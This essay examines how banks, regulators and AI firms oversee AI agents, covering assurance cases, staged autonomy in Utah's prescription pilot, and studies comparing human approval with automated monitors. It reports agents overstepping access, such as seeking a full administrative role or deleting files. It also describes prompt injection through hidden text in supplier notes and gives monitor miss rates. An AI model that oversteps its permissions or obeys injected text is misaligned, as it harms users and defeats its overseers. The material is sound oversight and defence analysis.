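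An assurance case begins with a top claim, which has to be specific enough to be disproved. For a payments agent, the claim might be "Fraud through changed bank details costs no more than €100,000 a year." "The payments agent is safe" is too vague to disprove. The case then states what the agent will be used for and the operating limits within which the claim holds. If the bank later lets the agent pay new suppliers or larger sums, the old case no longer covers what the agent does.

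The argument then breaks the top claim into smaller claims and explains why the top claim follows if they are all true. Many cases fail at this step because they contain plenty of evidence for the smaller claims but don't address a way harm could happen even if all those claims were true. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim. An engineer can settle whether a payment cap works by reading the code and trying to exceed the cap. Measuring how often a language model accepts a forged invoice takes many trials, because one successful demonstration is weak evidence of the overall rate.

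A good case also lists its known doubts. For each one, the authors either change the system or explain why they accept the risk. A named person then signs. That person needs the authority to refuse and enough technical help to understand what they are signing. Finally, the case states what would withdraw the approval, and the bank has to decide this in advance, because after a year of profitable operation there will always be a reason to keep going. One small branch of a case for the payments agent might look like this:

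The system is used for euro payments of up to €10,000 each to existing suppliers. The top claim is that fraud through changed bank details costs no more than €100,000 a year.

A fraudster gets paid only if the agent pays an account that is not on file or the account on file is false. The argument that the system limits fraud makes three claims. The first is that the payment software pays only accounts on file, and the evidence is the code and attempts to pay other accounts. The second is that staff phone the supplier about each change of account before the new account receives any money, and the evidence is call records and planted false requests. The third is that a cap limits the loss if either safeguard fails, because a changed account receives at most €10,000 before the supplier confirms that the money has arrived. The evidence for the cap is attempts to exceed it.

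DOUBT      A criminal may have changed the phone number first.
SIGNATURE  The head of payments.
WITHDRAW   If two frauds in one month get past the phone call, or
           if the model changes and nobody has repeated the tests.
```

This structure lets the bank work out which evidence matters most. Suppose suppliers change their details 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year, and one change in a thousand is fraudulent, making 73 attempted frauds a year. If the phone call catches 90 per cent, about seven get through, costing no more than €10,000 each and up to €73,000 a year in total, and the top claim holds. If the call catches only half, the cost could reach €365,000 and the claim fails, however well the software works. The bank should therefore put its effort into testing the phone calls, for example by planting false requests.

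The doubt about phone numbers is just as useful. If a criminal can persuade the bank to update a supplier's number on Monday, the clerk who phones on Tuesday will reach the criminal. The bank can close this gap by treating a new phone number as carefully as a new account. A full case would need many more branches, such as ones for mixed-up supplier names and for small errors that add up.

### What each safeguard does

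The firmest safeguards are limits that ordinary software enforces. A cleverly worded invoice might cause the model to break the bank's instruction never to pay more than €10,000, but the payment won't go through if the payment software rejects anything above that amount. The FSB's guidance, as 葉 describes it, extends this idea through a principle of "least agency", under which a firm gives an agent only the permissions and access it needs for its task. The payments agent can pay invoices without its tool for editing recipients' details, so the bank could remove that tool, and then no invoice could cause the agent to change an account number. The FSB also recommends a unique identifier for each agent, so that investigators can tell from the logs whether a person or an agent made a change.

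Limits do not stop a wrong payment that falls within them, so the bank also tests the agent before release. Its engineers can use a copy of the payment system that moves no money to run the agent on old invoices whose correct handling they know and on forged ones they have written themselves. They should also try to break the limits, because an untested cap may contain a simple programming error. They have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and they do not always control when that happens. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology firms and universities, noted that vendors often update their products at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

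Monitoring a system in use is meant to catch problems that testing missed and changes that have happened since. Mills points out that fraud patterns and customers' behaviour shift, so a model that performed well at release may get worse without anyone altering it, and that assurance for riskier uses "cannot be a one-off exercise". At the payments bank, one monitor might compare the name on each invoice with the name on the account and hold the payment if they don't match. Another might track the share of money going to recipients whose details changed recently, which may reveal an attack in which every payment looks normal. One member of the Consortium suggested that firms may also need to monitor a system's components in real time, not only its outputs, because errors will become harder to detect as adoption grows.

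Sample audits measure how well everything else is working. Suppose clerks pick 400 of yesterday's payments at random and work out from each invoice what the agent should have done. At five minutes each, this takes about 33 hours, or a day's work for four clerks. If the agent is overpaying by €3 on 2 per cent of payments, the sample will contain about eight of these errors, and the clerks will probably see the pattern on the first day. They would be very unlikely to find an error that affects one payment in a million, so audits cannot replace limits on rare and serious harms.

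Some errors will reach customers anyway, and the bank has to be able to correct them. It can easily recover a €3 overpayment by deducting it from the supplier's next invoice. An instant transfer to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, but the bank can refund the customer from its own funds. It can also make more payments reversible, for instance by holding the first payment to a changed account for a day. Both measures cost money, but they also weaken the case for prior approval.

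The last safeguard is the kill switch, but the agent keeps making payments until someone presses it. At about 2.3 payments a second, it would make some 1,400 more if a manager took ten minutes to notice a problem and press the button. Consortium members raised the same concern about markets, where agents may act too fast for the usual ways of escalating a problem. Some suggested predefined circuit breakers for higher-risk uses, so that software would stop the agent as soon as a measurement crossed a set limit.

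Stopping an agent can also do damage. Some Consortium members worried that shutting off a faulty system might impede payments across the financial system. Even one bank that halts its agent on the last day of the month may leave its customers' employees without their wages. To limit the damage, the payments bank could give its switch several settings, the mildest of which stops only payments to changed accounts. It could also keep an older program that pays regular invoices if the amount and the account have not changed. Staff should practise using both. A manager who suspects that using the switch will cause chaos is likely to wait for more evidence while the agent keeps making payments.

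### What people still decide

People still make decisions under this approach, but different ones. Mills describes a move from approving the steps an agent has prepared towards observing, where people set boundaries in advance and monitor outcomes. At the payments bank, somebody decides how much fraud is tolerable and whether €10,000 is the right cap. Somebody else judges whether the tests were hard enough, investigates alarms, and decides whether to restart the agent after a halt. These decisions are fewer and harder than invoice approvals. They require people who understand both payments and software, so a clerk who used to approve invoices may need training to make them.

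The bank still needs clerks. At five minutes each, phoning suppliers about 200 changed accounts takes about 17 hours a day, and the daily audit takes 33. If the monitors raise 500 alarms a day, checking them at five minutes each adds another 42 hours. The total is about 92 hours a day, or 12 clerks. That is far fewer than 208, but not so far below the 21 needed to review 1 per cent of payments. The bank also has to pay the engineers who run the tests and the monitors. The main gain is that the clerks' audit gives the bank an estimate of how often its agent is wrong, while an approval affects only one payment.

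Phoning the supplier before a new account receives money is a form of per-decision review. Supporters of assurance have no reason to object to the call, since their assurance case for the agent depends on it. They differ from supporters of individual approval over the default. Mitchell and colleagues hold that a decision that calls for judgement should go to a person. Under system-level assurance, a person approves an action only where the assurance case would fail without that approval, and the bank may drop the step once other evidence can replace it. How much the two sides differ in practice depends on how often such evidence exists.

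Responsibility also moves from the clerk to whoever signs the assurance case. This answers part of the complaint that approvers become scapegoats, because the person who signs also has some power over the budget, the limits and the release date. In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime already makes named executives accountable for their areas and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules. Mills expects this to become harder to apply as agents gain autonomy. He suggests that a firm will struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control when people only observe. Firms have asked for clearer guidance on which steps count as reasonable. An assurance case could serve as a record of those steps, but executives could also commission one mainly to protect themselves.

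### When assurance becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years, and that the work had become a box-ticking exercise. They left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, still signed the work off. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

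Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the safety case method is partly to blame. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could cause harm. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Her criticism applies to a bank, where the team writing the case usually wants the agent to go live and can treat a year without a known fraud as evidence of safety, as happened with the Nimrod's 30 years of flying.

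Approvals also turn into paperwork, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but that gives a bank no reason to trust its own assurance case. Supporters of assurance can make a better argument, that banks can guard against the failures Haddon-Cave and Leveson described. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the equipment write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. A bank could also have a separate team try to disprove the case, and reward it for each forged invoice that gets paid in a test. Approval should end automatically when the conditions for withdrawing it are met, so that continuing after two frauds in a month requires a new signature.

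The case for a payments agent is easier to test than the case for an aircraft, because the agent produces 200,000 results a day. If the predicted error rate was 0.1 per cent and the audits find 2 per cent, the case was clearly mistaken. This advantage mostly disappears for very rare failures. As with the Nimrod, the bank then has a long record without a disaster and doesn't know how much that record proves.

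A harder problem is that suppliers hold much of the evidence. In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, third parties provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, as 凤凰网 reports. A firm learns nothing by copying those assurances into its own case. It can still defend claims about software it controls, such as the cap on payments to changed accounts, because its engineers can try to break the cap themselves. It has much less basis for claims about how the model will behave after the supplier's next update.

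## The case for widening autonomy in stages

A third position is that the choice between review and assurance is partly a matter of timing. At first, people approve everything an agent does. They then let it take the kinds of action it has handled well without approval, but keep reviewing actions that are large, irreversible or unusual. Many employers treat new staff this way. They may raise a new clerk's €500 payment limit after a good year, but they never remove it.

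### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities in AI safety, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In a companion report on agents to its latest edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people cannot approve every step of a long task. They propose that greater autonomy be "earned rather than granted by default". Developers would use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its level of autonomy in advance.

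Some actions still require approval, however good the agent's record is. Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which lists four reasons to involve a person: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the behaviour is unusual, or the user has set a boundary. The payments agent might therefore always ask before paying more than €10,000 or sending an instant transfer to a new recipient. It might also ask when an invoice is three times a supplier's usual amount, or when a customer wants to see every payment to a particular firm. The Financial Stability Board's approval triggers are based on similar reasoning.

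Sorting actions by type is already common. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Methods for adjusting these rules to an agent's record are less developed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that regulation and governance have not yet caught up with autonomy that grows with performance, and their principle includes no numerical threshold for reliability.

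### How a stage gate works

At a stage gate, an organisation decides whether to widen an agent's autonomy. Before the agent starts, the organisation has to choose which class of decisions the gate covers, what evidence is needed to pass, how much sampling continues afterwards, and what would trigger a return to full review.

Suppose the bank starts its agent on only 2,000 payments a day, which 21 clerks can review, and leaves the other 198,000 to its old process. The gate covers payments under €1,000 to suppliers whose account details have not changed for a year. The clerks review 40,000 such payments in 30 days. The bank decided beforehand to release this class from review if the clerks found no more than 40 wrong payments, or one in a thousand, and caught at least 80 per cent of the errors that managers had planted.

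The agent passes, and the bank lets it make 120,000 of these payments a day without approval. Each morning clerks check a random 400 from the day before, and if three or more are wrong, the bank goes back to approving every payment of this class in advance. At an error rate of one in a thousand, chance alone would set off this trigger about three times a year. If the rate rose to 2 per cent, the first day's sample would almost certainly set it off. A more sensitive trigger would detect smaller changes but raise more false alarms, and managers might start to ignore it.

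The agent's record depends on how well the clerks check its work, so the planted errors test the clerks. Suppose the agent gets two payments in a thousand wrong and tired clerks notice half of them. They will report one error in a thousand, which meets the target. Approval fatigue is one of the main reasons for relaxing review, but it can also make the agent's record look good enough to justify doing so. In this example the agent would not gain autonomy, because the clerks would also catch only half of the planted errors.

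### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a public trial of staged autonomy in medicine. The state allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI to renew prescriptions, which normally only licensed professionals may do. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

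The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Both sides had signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. In phase one, doctors review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

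Utah's signed agreement has doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients in total, and *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, gives the same number. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, instead reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 reviews. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. Under the 250-patient total, if each patient renewed one drug and demand were even across the list, doctors would see about seven renewals from that class before the system could issue them without prior approval.

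The agreement also sets no pass mark for the gate, though it lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and News From The States reported that the state may modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Without a pass mark, officials will have to decide what results are good enough after seeing them.

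The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose members learned of the pilot only after it had started, called for its suspension in April. The board argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, which will no longer be the case once phase two begins.

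The latest results cover the pilot's first five months, in which the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor supported 97 per cent of all the renewal recommendations. The system referred the other 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, who judged 31 per cent of these referrals overly cautious. So out of every 100 requests, the system recommended about two renewals that neither doctor supported and made about nine referrals that the doctor judged overly cautious. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

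These figures are encouraging, but the 97 per cent is biased in the system's favour. The second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, although the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. According to undated slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. Agreement between clinicians is a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement, since doctors often differ.

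The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a letter to the licensing board that agreement is not the same as safety, and it wanted independent evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a problem it had never asked about. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Two doctors who read a history that omitted the ulcer could both approve the renewal.

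About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between the system and doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. These findings support continuing phase one, but they are a weaker basis for removing prior review, because doctors were there to stop bad renewals and 250 patients are too few to reveal a rare but serious error.

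### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have widened its autonomy themselves, without a formal gate. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common. New users stopped the agent in about 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

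Anthropic infers that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent rather than abandoned oversight. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, but a user who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The agent also limits itself to some extent, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that require people to approve every action. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, but the conclusion is a reasonable reading of the data.

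The data cannot show that the change was safe, because the study did not count the harmful actions that users missed. Two groups could both interrupt 9 per cent of turns even if one stopped every harmful action and the other stopped none, interrupting only when the agent was slow. In Anthropic's sample, people gave missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, and in another 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

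The closest thing to a measure of outcomes comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people can intervene less without the work getting worse. But Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded, the product was improving throughout, and an agent can complete a task while also doing damage that nobody notices.

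Experienced users may also differ from new ones in other ways. Everyone in the comparison of approval rates had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. People whose agent had deleted their files may have stopped using it long before then. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may have switched on automatic approval because the default settings did not suit them.

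Software is also easier to oversee than most work, because a programmer can run the code and test it before release. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in finance or medicine, where checking an agent's output can take considerable effort. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's API, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. A bank that copied programmers' habits would be applying them to payments it might be unable to recover.

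### Easy cases and hard ones

An agent builds most of its record on easy cases, because most cases are easy. Suppose clerks review 10,000 payments the agent has handled, of which 100 go to suppliers with new account details. The agent gets ten of those 100 wrong, but only one of the other 9,900. Its overall error rate is 0.11 per cent, even though it mishandles one in ten of the payments most likely to involve fraud.

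Doctronic's original proposal had a similar problem. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 per cent of the time, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription no longer suits the patient. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

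Supporters of staging can reply that each class of decision should have its own record and its own test for widening autonomy. They are right, but this makes progress slow. If the bank's clerks see 20 payments to changed accounts a day, they need 50 days to review 1,000 of them. Classes that never produce enough evidence, and there may be some, should stay under review indefinitely. The coding data suggest that people left to themselves don't follow this approach. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

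Removing review can also change the kinds of cases the agent receives. Once criminals learn that the bank no longer checks payments under €1,000, they will send invoices for €950. The agent's earlier record is weak evidence of how it will handle them, because few people tried to exploit small payments while clerks still checked them. In Utah, outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The bank can reduce the risk by checking a sample of payments after release and capping what any one recipient can receive in a day, but neither measure guarantees that it will spot the fraud before it loses money.

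### Pressure to keep moving forward

A company usually gains from making its system more autonomous and loses from making it less so. Doctronic told Perrone in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and it hopes to add more drugs to the list. One of its founders has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have judged many referrals too cautious. That might well help patients, but the 91 per cent agreement was measured before any such tuning. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy at Stanford, calls this risk "scope creep". Once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the original version faced.

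Utah's officials have resisted some of this pressure, describing overcaution as welcome in a new system and saying they were in no rush to reduce it. They have also tightened requirements on patient records and removed at least one drug from the list (Perrone reports several, including one for irregular heartbeats). But the state made these changes while doctors were still approving every renewal, when they cost the company little. Reversing a stage would be harder after the company has planned its staffing around automation.

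The payments bank would face the same difficulty. If its trigger goes off, 120,000 payments a day need approval again. Even at thirty seconds each, that takes 125 clerks, and the bank may have kept only 25. A manager in that position has a strong incentive to decide that the three wrong payments in the sample were bad luck.

The bank can make it easier to go back to an earlier stage. It can route the affected payments through its old software, accept that some suppliers will wait, and make the trigger automatic. Somebody whose bonus does not depend on the agent should decide whether to resume. Autonomy could also expire unless somebody renews it, so that the agent's supporters have to make their case again. Utah's agreement does something similar by limiting the state's waiver to 12 months, with the option of an extension. After any change to the model, the bank should return the affected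 classes to an earlier stage until it has new evidence.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

As an agent takes over routine work, its reviewers see fewer cases, and the ones they see are more unusual. A clerk who handles only exceptions, for example, may forget what a normal invoice looks like. Bainbridge described much the same problem in plant operators. Under the final phase of Utah's agreement, doctors would routinely check no more than a tenth of renewals. There is no evidence yet from the pilot on whether their judgement would suffer, because they have reviewed every renewal so far.

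The bank's daily audit helps keep clerks in practice on ordinary cases, because they work out for themselves how to handle each invoice. But it needs only four clerks a day, and four clerks cannot do the work of 125. The bank could rotate a larger group through the audit, though it would have to train more people than it needs on a normal day. If it is unwilling to pay for that, it should not count a return to full review among its safeguards, and should release only payments that it could tolerate stopping altogether.

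## How well people and automated monitors catch harmful actions

Even a bank that keeps its clerks in practice needs to know how many harmful payments they would stop, and whether software would stop more. Several research teams measured this in 2026, but most studied coding agents, whose users already answer many approval requests. Their percentages are therefore only a rough guide for payments.

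### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they approved or refused an agent's actions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

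The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue explains some of the failures but not most, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with the monitor as the default. The test also suited the monitor, which is meant to block plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the monitor refused in the experiment, so a high block rate could partly reflect a monitor that blocks too much.

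A bigger doubt is whether paid testers behave like staff with something to lose. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, so they may have concentrated on the coding and treated the prompts as a nuisance. A payments clerk who could be disciplined for approving a fraud would probably do better than 13.6 per cent, but we cannot tell from this experiment how much better.

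Evidence from real users, who have more at stake, is only slightly more reassuring. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated monitor. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose between manual approval and the monitor, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs.

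*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, those 65 reported approving without close review more often than the others did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. This second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

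### Why people approve prompts and reject plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for what it will do. The high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. Rejecting a plan usually doesn't mean that the user has prevented serious harm, since they may just prefer another approach.

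The contrast suggests that people are better at judging an agent's plan than its requests for permission. A plan arrives before the work starts, in ordinary language, and concerns something the user already has a view on. Permission prompts arrive dozens of times during the work, often show a line of code, and stall the task if refused. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while only 34 per cent did so because it was about to run a risky command. Even among developers who closely checked most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers.

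An approval prompt may also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, points out that a prompt shows the command but not its effects. Suppose an agent asks to build a project that contains a malicious component. Even a careful reviewer sees only a routine build command and approves it, and the component then reads the user's private login key. Where the reports gave the outcome, 40 per cent of the harms were unrecoverable, though this may overstate the true share because people are more likely to write about a lost drive than a restored file.

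The payments bank could use this difference by having a clerk approve one plan for a batch of 40 invoices, with any changed account numbers listed at the top. A clerk who knows the customer might well ask why two suppliers have changed banks in the same week. The bank would then need software to enforce the approved plan, because the clerk would no longer see the individual payments.

### Showing what an action would do

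Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, then ask permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

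With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 32.5 per cent. The rate was lowest, at 24.2 per cent, with a design that used the same facts as the log but also stated the consequence, for example that a file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

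Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence added a further 7.9 percentage points, but this gain is uncertain because each design had only 20 users. Their interval runs from a gain of almost 20 points to a loss of almost 4. Stating the consequence made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

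The better screens had drawbacks. Volunteers approved 85.8 per cent of legitimate requests when the screen stated the consequence, down from 91.7 per cent with the conventional prompt, and their median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. If the bank's clerks did as well as the volunteers, they would still approve almost a quarter of the harmful payments.

Clerks would probably do worse than the volunteers, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while a clerk might see one unsafe request a week. The volunteers caught between 45 and 76 per cent of unsafe requests. Anthropic's testers, who each met a single dangerous command during a coding session, caught 14 per cent. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but people caught far more when harmful requests were common and checking them was the whole task.

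A third experiment fits this pattern. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision and finished the simulated day in under two and a half minutes, so they had little time to get tired.

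Some of the actions they allowed were hardly harmful. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68 per cent of the remaining harmful actions. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

Yan also let a second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only 39.6 per cent of the overreach. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the overreach.

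### What reviewers think they are doing

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. These answers are self-reported, so the true level of care is probably lower. One interviewee said reading every request was exhausting, and another said clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of having an agent.

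About three quarters of them said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and nearly two thirds said the same of unexpected requests. This supports the moderate form of per-decision review, but selective checking works less well against a fraud designed to look expected, such as a familiar supplier's invoice for the usual amount, with one digit of the account number changed.

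Reviewers can also approve a correct result that the agent reached in the wrong way. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the fault only when they went through the agent's steps.

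A payments clerk could miss something similar if the agent reads last month's invoice by mistake and the amount happens to be the same this month. The payment is right, so the clerk approves it and the agent's record improves. If the agent repeats the mistake next month, when the amounts differ, it will get the payment wrong.

Reviewers can't realistically read everything an agent does. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, more than 7,000 words, to answer one trivia question about where American presidents were born. The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker way to check another task, tracking the flies' legs. He plotted the left and right front legs on one graph, because they should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. The graph would not reveal every error, since labels shifted by a single video frame could still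 look plausible. But it shows that useful review requires someone who knows what the work should look like and can spot the detail that would reveal a mistake.

### Warnings that a trader could dismiss

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business made an expensive mistake by overriding a software warning. The trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million, but an input error created an order for $444 billion. According to the final notice the FCA published in May 2024, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The system let the trader dismiss the window without reading the rest, and the trader did so. Reading all 711 warnings at five seconds each would have taken about an hour.

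Hard limits, which the trader could not override, stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a program that sold shares gradually. It had sold $1.4 billion worth across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. They criticised it for having no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order, and for responding too slowly to its own alerts.

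No AI agent was involved, and one bad day is little evidence of how often traders ignore warnings. But the same order was subject to both warnings, which worked only if somebody read them, and limits, which worked automatically except where the firm had failed to set one.

### How an automated monitor decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how the company's monitor, an AI model, makes decisions. Actions that only read data go ahead without a check, as do changes to files inside the user's project, which the user can normally reverse. Everything else goes to the monitor, including commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project.

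The monitor checks the action against more than 20 rules, which prohibit things like destroying data, sending it outside the organisation and weakening security. It then considers whether the user authorised the action, and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them. In one case inside the company, somebody asked an agent for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. The monitor blocked it because the role gave far more access than the person had requested.

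Each check has up to two stages. In the first, the model quickly classifies the action as block or allow, leaning towards block. If the result is block, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through it before making a final decision. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

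Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. At those rates, the payments bank would hold about 17,000 harmless payments a day with the first stage alone and 800 with both. But on a set of real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

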